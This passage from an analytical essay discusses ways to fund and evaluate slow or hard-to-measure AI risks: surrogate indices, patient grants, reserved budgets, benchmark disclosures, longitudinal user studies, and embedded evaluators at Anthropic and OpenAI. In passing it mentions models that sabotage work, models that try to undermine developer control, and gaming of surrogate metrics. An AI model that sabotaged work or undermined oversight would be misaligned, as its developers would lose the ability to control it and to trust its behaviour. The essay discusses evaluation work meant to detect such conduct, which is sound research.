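Labs and funders can act before anyone has those records. Some measures would make research on slow risks cheaper or easier to fund, which would be useful even if measurability bias is small. Most of the evidence for these measures comes from other fields, and some of it shows how they can fail.

### Predicting a late outcome from early ones

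If a year-long study would take too long, a tester can try to predict its result from the first few weeks. To do this, Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine data from an experiment that has so far recorded only early outcomes with older records on people whose early and late outcomes are both known.

From the older records, the analyst estimates the surrogate index, which is the average late outcome Y among people with the same early outcomes S and background characteristics X:

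index(S, X) = E[Y | S, X]

The analyst then calculates the index for everyone in the experiment. The predicted long-term effect is the average index in the treated group minus the average in the control group. In the simplest case, where the relationship is linear, this becomes:

predicted effect = g₁d₁ + g₂d₂ + …

Here d₁ is the treatment's effect on the first early outcome, and g₁ is the change in the late outcome associated with a one-unit change in that early outcome in the older records.

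For example, suppose that in older records, loneliness after a year is 0.04 standard deviations lower for each extra hour a week spent with friends at one month, and 0.10 higher for each extra point on a dependence scale. If a new chatbot cuts time with friends by half an hour a week and raises dependence by 0.2 points, the predicted increase in loneliness is (−0.04 × −0.5) + (0.10 × 0.2), or 0.04 standard deviations.

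The prediction is reliable only under these assumptions:

- **Unconfoundedness.** The treated and control groups do not differ systematically, which random assignment ensures.
- **Surrogacy.** Once the analyst knows a person's early outcomes and background, knowing whether that person received the treatment says nothing more about the late outcome.
- **Comparability.** Early outcomes predict the late one in the same way in the older records and in the experiment.

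Athey and colleagues prove that the available data cannot contradict these assumptions if the experiment does not measure the late outcome. Testing whether an index works therefore requires a study long enough to measure that outcome.

Athey and colleagues tested their index against a known long-term result. In the late 1980s, a California program helped welfare recipients find work. In Riverside County, researchers randomly assigned 4,405 people to the program and 1,040 to a control group, then followed them for nine years. The program raised employment over that period by an average of 6.4 percentage points. Athey and colleagues set this result aside and tried to predict it from the first few quarters, using an index built from the records of 13,725 people in three other places.

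| Quarters of early data | Average effect so far | Effect predicted by the index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 3 | 10.4 points | 4.2 points |
| 6 | 11.7 points | 6.1 points |
| 12 | 10.8 points | 6.5 points |

Because the program's benefits faded, the average effect over the first six quarters was nearly twice the true long-term effect. The index estimated the long-term effect to within 0.3 points, seven and a half years before it could be measured directly.

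After one quarter, however, the index was badly wrong. Its 95% confidence interval was still narrow, from about 0.5 to 1.7 points, because it accounted for chance variation but not for a false assumption. Athey and colleagues could tell that six quarters were enough only because they had data for all 36. Even then, comparability did not hold exactly, since people in Riverside ended up with an employment rate about one point lower than people elsewhere with the same early outcomes. Without the surrogacy assumption, the six-quarter data were compatible with anything from a fall of 18.6 points to a rise of 12.4.

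Athey and colleagues therefore propose a "library" of indices that have matched long-term results in several studies. For chatbots, researchers could start one with a few year-long studies that record many early outcomes. Later studies could then stop after a month or two. The year-long studies would be useful even if the models they tested were gone by the end, because their main purpose would be to help researchers interpret short studies of later models.

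An index can also fail when someone finds a new way to raise the early outcome. Athey and colleagues give the example of clickbait: clicks predict sales if the older records come from informative ads, but a misleading ad can raise clicks without making anyone want the product. Similarly, a developer could train a chatbot to suggest calling a friend, which would improve its score on a test of its replies whether or not users made the call. An index that included how users spent their time would be harder to inflate this way.

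### Google's ad load and a fatal surrogate

Google used a similar approach to decide how many ads to show. In *Focusing on the Long-term*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) studied how people's willingness to click on search ads changes with experience. More ads can bring in more money at first, but people who see poor ones learn to ignore ads.

To measure this learning, the researchers showed randomly chosen groups of users different ads for an extended period, then showed all the groups the same ads. Any remaining difference in clicking had to come from what people had learned. The researchers used such experiments to build a model that predicts the long-term change from early measures, such as ad relevance and the quality of the pages the ads lead to.

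Google later halved the number of ads on its mobile search pages. Hohnhold and colleagues conclude that focusing on user satisfaction can maintain or even raise long-term revenue. For example, if the removed ads had supplied 10% of all clicks, users would have had to become about 11% more likely to click on the remaining ads to make up the loss.

An AI company could copy the design by giving groups of users different versions of a chatbot for three months, moving everyone to the same version, and then comparing the groups' habits. The persistence experiments did this on a smaller scale by taking away the AI assistant and giving everyone the same problems. Google had a financial reason to measure the long-term effect, because users who learned to ignore ads cost it money. Users who become dependent on a chatbot, however, may bring in more money, so a company that used long-term revenue as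 its late outcome could conclude that dependence was good.

The best-known warning about surrogate measures comes from medicine. People with irregular extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, so in the 1980s many doctors prescribed drugs to suppress those beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether this saved lives. It randomly assigned patients to a drug or a placebo only if a drug had already reduced their extra beats. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo (Echt, Liebson and colleagues, 1991).

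As doctors expected, the drugs reduced extra heartbeats, the surrogate for risk of death, but they more than doubled the death rate. Extra beats did predict death, but the drugs also affected the heart in other ways, so the change in extra beats was not a valid surrogate for the drugs' effect on deaths. Adding more early measures would have helped only if one of them had detected the harmful effect. Surrogates also made blood cancer trials faster, but that doesn't show that those surrogates were valid.

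The early outcomes in the job-training study included employment itself, measured sooner, while the surrogate in CAST was different from the outcome that mattered. This suggests that users' loneliness after a month is a safer guide to their loneliness after a year than any score for a chatbot's replies.

Testers can calibrate short tests of long tasks against full runs, since agents have already completed many, but they have no equivalent data for loss of control. If every AI system in the older records stayed under control, an index built from those records would predict no risk for a new system, whatever its test scores. More capable systems may also behave differently from earlier ones with the same scores, which would violate the comparability assumption.

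Testers can still calibrate their simulations against nearer-term outcomes, for example by checking whether models that sabotage work in simulations also sabotage work inside the company that built them. This would make the simulations more informative, but estimating the probability of losing control from such incidents would still require judgment.

### Longer grants and riskier bets

A researcher who needs two years to get results will struggle with a one-year grant. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) examined whether patient funding changes what biologists produce. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) usually funds a specific project for three to five years, and scientists need results to get a renewal. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private funder, instead appoints a scientist for five years and allows changes of direction. It is fairly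 lenient at the first review, and it phases out the money gradually if it does not renew the appointment.

The study compared 73 HHMI scientists with 393 others who had won prestigious early-career prizes and worked under the usual NIH grants. It estimates that HHMI's support raised the number of papers by 39% and the number among the most cited 1% by 96%. HHMI scientists also published 35% more papers that were cited less than the scientist's least-cited earlier work. The increase in both successes and failures suggests that these scientists were taking bigger risks.

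HHMI did not choose its scientists at random. Azoulay and colleagues gave more weight to the prize winners who most resembled the HHMI scientists, but HHMI's reviewers may have noticed promise that does not appear in a publication record. HHMI also provides generous funding, so the length of the appointment may explain only part of the difference. The study is good evidence that HHMI's program as a whole suits outstanding scientists, but weaker evidence that a longer grant would improve an average team's work.

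HHMI reduces the reward for quick results, like the patient government in the model of the aid agency. A funder of AI evaluations could do the same by supporting a team for five years to follow chatbot users. There would be no findings by the first review, so the funder could instead check whether participants were staying in the study and whether the data were good.

In Open Philanthropy's essay *Hits-based Giving* (2016), Holden Karnofsky argued that a funder should support projects that will probably fail if a rare success would more than outweigh the failures. Such a funder cannot insist on strong evidence in advance. His historical examples include the agricultural research behind the Green Revolution and the development of the contraceptive pill.

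Suppose each grant costs $1 million and has a 10% chance of producing benefits worth $50 million. The average grant then returns five times its cost. But a funder that makes ten such grants has a 35% chance of seeing no success, so ten failures would not prove that its judgment was poor. A funder whose judgment really is poor could also use this to explain its failures. Famous successes don't show whether a funder's judgment is good either, because few people write about the equally bold grants that achieved nothing.

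In a 2022 review, Nuño Sempere estimated that the $200 million Open Philanthropy granted for criminal justice reform between 2013 and 2021 did less good than other grants in the same part of its portfolio, such as those for global health. Sempere argued that Open Philanthropy could have realized this sooner, and so had kept funding the work for too long. A funder can reduce this risk by writing down, before the first payment, what would make it stop.

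Hits-based giving, which accepts many failed projects in exchange for a few large successes, suits research into new methods for testing future systems, because one good method could help every lab. It suits a large study of users less well, because a well-run study would be useful to developers and regulators even if it found no increase in loneliness.

### A reserved share, and how to keep weak work out of it

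A funder could reserve part of its budget for risks that are hard to measure, so that slow studies compete only with one another. No published comparison appears to show how such a reserve affects a portfolio of AI evaluations, but the earlier example of an easy risk and a hard one illustrates the possible gains and losses. A biased evaluator who gives the hard risk 16% of a $10 million budget loses a quarter of the achievable value. Reserving 30% for the hard risk would reduce the loss to about 15%. With a budget of $2 million, 16% would be the ideal share, and reserving 30% would lose about 1% of the achievable value.

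In that example, a moderate reserve does much more good if the evaluator is biased than harm if the evaluator is unbiased. This assumes the reserve pays for competent work. If the projects were so weak that k, the rate at which testing produces value, fell from 0.2 to 0.02, the reserved $3 million would produce about 6 units of value instead of 45.

Weak work is a real danger because a reserve lowers the competition, and hard subjects make poor results easier to excuse. A funder could take several precautions:

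- Let unspent money roll over to the next year, so that staff do not have to approve bad proposals to use up the reserve.
- Define eligibility by what a study will observe and for how long. A benchmark that scores single replies should not qualify because its title mentions dependence.
- Have specialists in the method judge the design before anyone knows the results.
- Move a risk back into ordinary competition once good cheap tests for it exist.

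Pilot studies would also help. With $3 million, a funder could pay for eight pilots at $50,000 each and then give the best two teams $1.3 million each for a full study. A pilot can show how many participants drop out and how closely their first and last scores match. The closeness of that match determines how many people the full study needs, so a team that had measured it would be much less likely to run a study too small to detect an effect.

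Within the reserve, the funder could review proposals side by side, since donors who saw two charities together gave more weight to the number of lives saved. Those donors had accurate figures, but the funder would have to rely on applicants' rough guesses about which decision a study could change, how likely it is to change it, and how much harm that would prevent. Reviewers might trust a confident guess more than a careful one. Comparing quick proposals with slow ones would also favor the quick ones, because their numbers are more familiar.

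### Stating what a benchmark leaves out

Developers can disclose what a benchmark leaves out with very little effort. Yu and colleagues recommend that the developers of every safety benchmark state which risks it covers, which it excludes and what it assumes about how people will use the system. Only 72 of the 210 benchmarks they reviewed came with such a statement. For example, if a benchmark tests attempts to get past a model's safeguards, its developers could say that it excludes manipulation over several turns.

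The statement would need to include how long each test lasts and whether it observes any people to make neglect of slow harms visible. Readers of an ImpactBench score, for instance, would learn that it comes from conversations of up to six turns with simulated users. Yu and colleagues do not test whether such statements change how people interpret scores. Developers might also copy the same sentence into every paper, or companies might quote a score without its statement.

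Developers could add data on how often users make each kind of request, which outsiders often lack. Yu and colleagues multiply this frequency by the share of test prompts the model does not refuse. Claude 3 Haiku refused similar shares of prompts about self-harm (97.8%) and hateful or toxic prompts (95.1%), but in the WildChat collection, self-harm accounted for 0.05% of requests and hate or toxicity for 0.14%. By this calculation, the model would give an unsafe answer about self-harm in roughly one of every 100,000 requests and a hateful or toxic answer in about seven.

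This helps a developer decide which failures to fix first. But it treats each request separately, so it would not detect a user whose dependence grows over hundreds of conversations.

### Following users from one model to the next

To detect growing dependence, researchers have to follow the same people while the developer keeps replacing the model. Suppose a service releases a new model every ten weeks, and a random half of the study participants receive each one four weeks late. Over a year, researchers would get five randomized comparisons and a continuous record of how the participants changed. The comparisons could show which update made people use the service more, but only if the effect appeared within four weeks.

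The continuous record would still need a comparison group, since people's lives change over a year for many other reasons. People who volunteer may also differ from those who do not. And a developer that already suspects the old model is harmful should not keep half the participants on it. Even so, staggered updates would require little change from a developer, because companies already often release new versions gradually.

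Outside researchers cannot do this without the developer's help. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose giving independent auditors deep but secure access to nonpublic information, including staff interviews and records of how a company divides its computing power. Confidential material could stay on the company's premises, where a few members of the audit team would examine it under strict agreements.

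Their proposal is unusual in explicitly covering slow social harms. Its four categories of risk are misuse, unintended behavior, information security, and social phenomena such as addiction to AI. Under the proposal, auditors should also list the conditions under which a finding remains valid, and the finding should expire when those conditions change. A finding about how a chatbot affects its users could then remain valid after a minor update but expire if the model's personality changed.

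Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance and describe the lowest as the best that current practice achieves. The two highest are not yet feasible. They support the scheme largely by comparing it with practices in industries such as financial auditing, and some contributors work for organizations that could gain money or influence from it. Brundage and colleagues also recommend urgently looking for ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

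### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Apollo Research argues that testing a finished model could not have caught incidents like the one involving Hugging Face, because they arose much earlier in development. This is the main argument for putting outside evaluators inside AI companies. Anthropic adds that it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. Outside evaluators can see that material and tell the public what they conclude.

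Anthropic gave its employee-like access to six METR staff. OpenAI's agreements with its four assessors are narrower, as described in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* and the assessors' own announcements:

- Apollo Research will examine whether models try to undermine their developers' control. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will work at OpenAI for four months.
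- METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and expects to test the company's monitoring again.
- Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.
- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing the scope and quality of OpenAI's internal alignment tests, as Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains.

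Transluce's review comes closest of these to checking for measurability bias, since outsiders will see which tests OpenAI runs and what they miss. But it covers only alignment tests. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI as saying that the initial assessments focus on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. Nobody in the pilot is assigned to study how months of ChatGPT use affect people, and six weeks or even four months would be too short to do so. So far, embedded evaluators have therefore added more scrutiny of risks from future systems than of delayed effects.

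The terms also limit what Apollo Research can publish. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence, though not just because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo Research can use what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo Research may say so and explain how the refusal affects its conclusions, so that readers at least know where the gaps are.

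### What METR saw at Anthropic, and what readers can see

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows what evaluators can do with deep access to a company. METR's staff studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, which matters mainly for the risk from future systems. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI, and the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff about 11 weeks. That is only about half a year of one person's work, so permission was probably a greater obstacle than money.

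METR concluded that Anthropic was likely improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate seen from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that data on unreleased models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7, in one of Anthropic's earlier documents, to about 1.9. Someone who looked only at released models could have missed part of the speed-up.

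METR could also compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. Anthropic's public risk report in August described a significant but less than twofold speed-up from AI. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied 1.97. The public statement was defensible, but it gave readers little idea of how close to twofold the speed-up might be.

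The evaluators have also disagreed with Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) judged that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because a staff survey provided little evidence. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but said they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

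Readers have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic had the right to redact any nonpublic information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect information that could speed up other developers. That concern is reasonable, since publishing a faster way to train models could increase the danger METR was investigating. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material.

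According to Bot Mutiny, the evidence METR saw but could not describe included estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The most prominent evidence it could describe is a benchmark index. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on this index had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), but other analyses of the data gave values from 1.1 to 2.9. Redaction can therefore bias the public record toward benchmark scores, even when the evaluators relied more on other evidence.

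Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion. This check was the part of the original plan that came closest to the internal records needed to learn whether one kind of work displaces another. Even embedded reviewers may not get such records if the company can change the scope of the review partway through.

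METR acknowledges that criticizing redactions could affect its future access. One member of its team had also discussed a role at Anthropic and declined an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Brundage and colleagues recommend mandatory disclosure of financial ties and a waiting period for people who move between auditors and companies. They also suggest giving unredacted reports to company boards and, in some cases, regulators. A regulator with the full report could check whether the redacted evidence supports METR's conclusion without revealing that evidence to Anthropic's competitors.

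### Matching remedies to risks

The table shows which meaning of "long horizon" each measure mainly serves.

| Measure | What it mainly serves | Main way it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate index | Delayed effects; also long tasks, if testers have full runs to calibrate on | The treatment does harm that the early outcomes miss |
| Longer grants | Delayed effects and slow work on future-system risks | Teams without promising ideas keep their funding |
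| Hits-based giving | New methods for future-system risks | Nobody stops a failing bet |
| Reserved share with side-by-side review | All three, depending on the eligibility rules | Weak or relabeled projects fill it |
| Stated blind spots | All three | The statement becomes boilerplate |
| User studies across model versions | Delayed effects | Participants or the developer drop out |
| Embedded evaluators | So far, mainly future-system risks | The company narrows the scope or redacts the best evidence |
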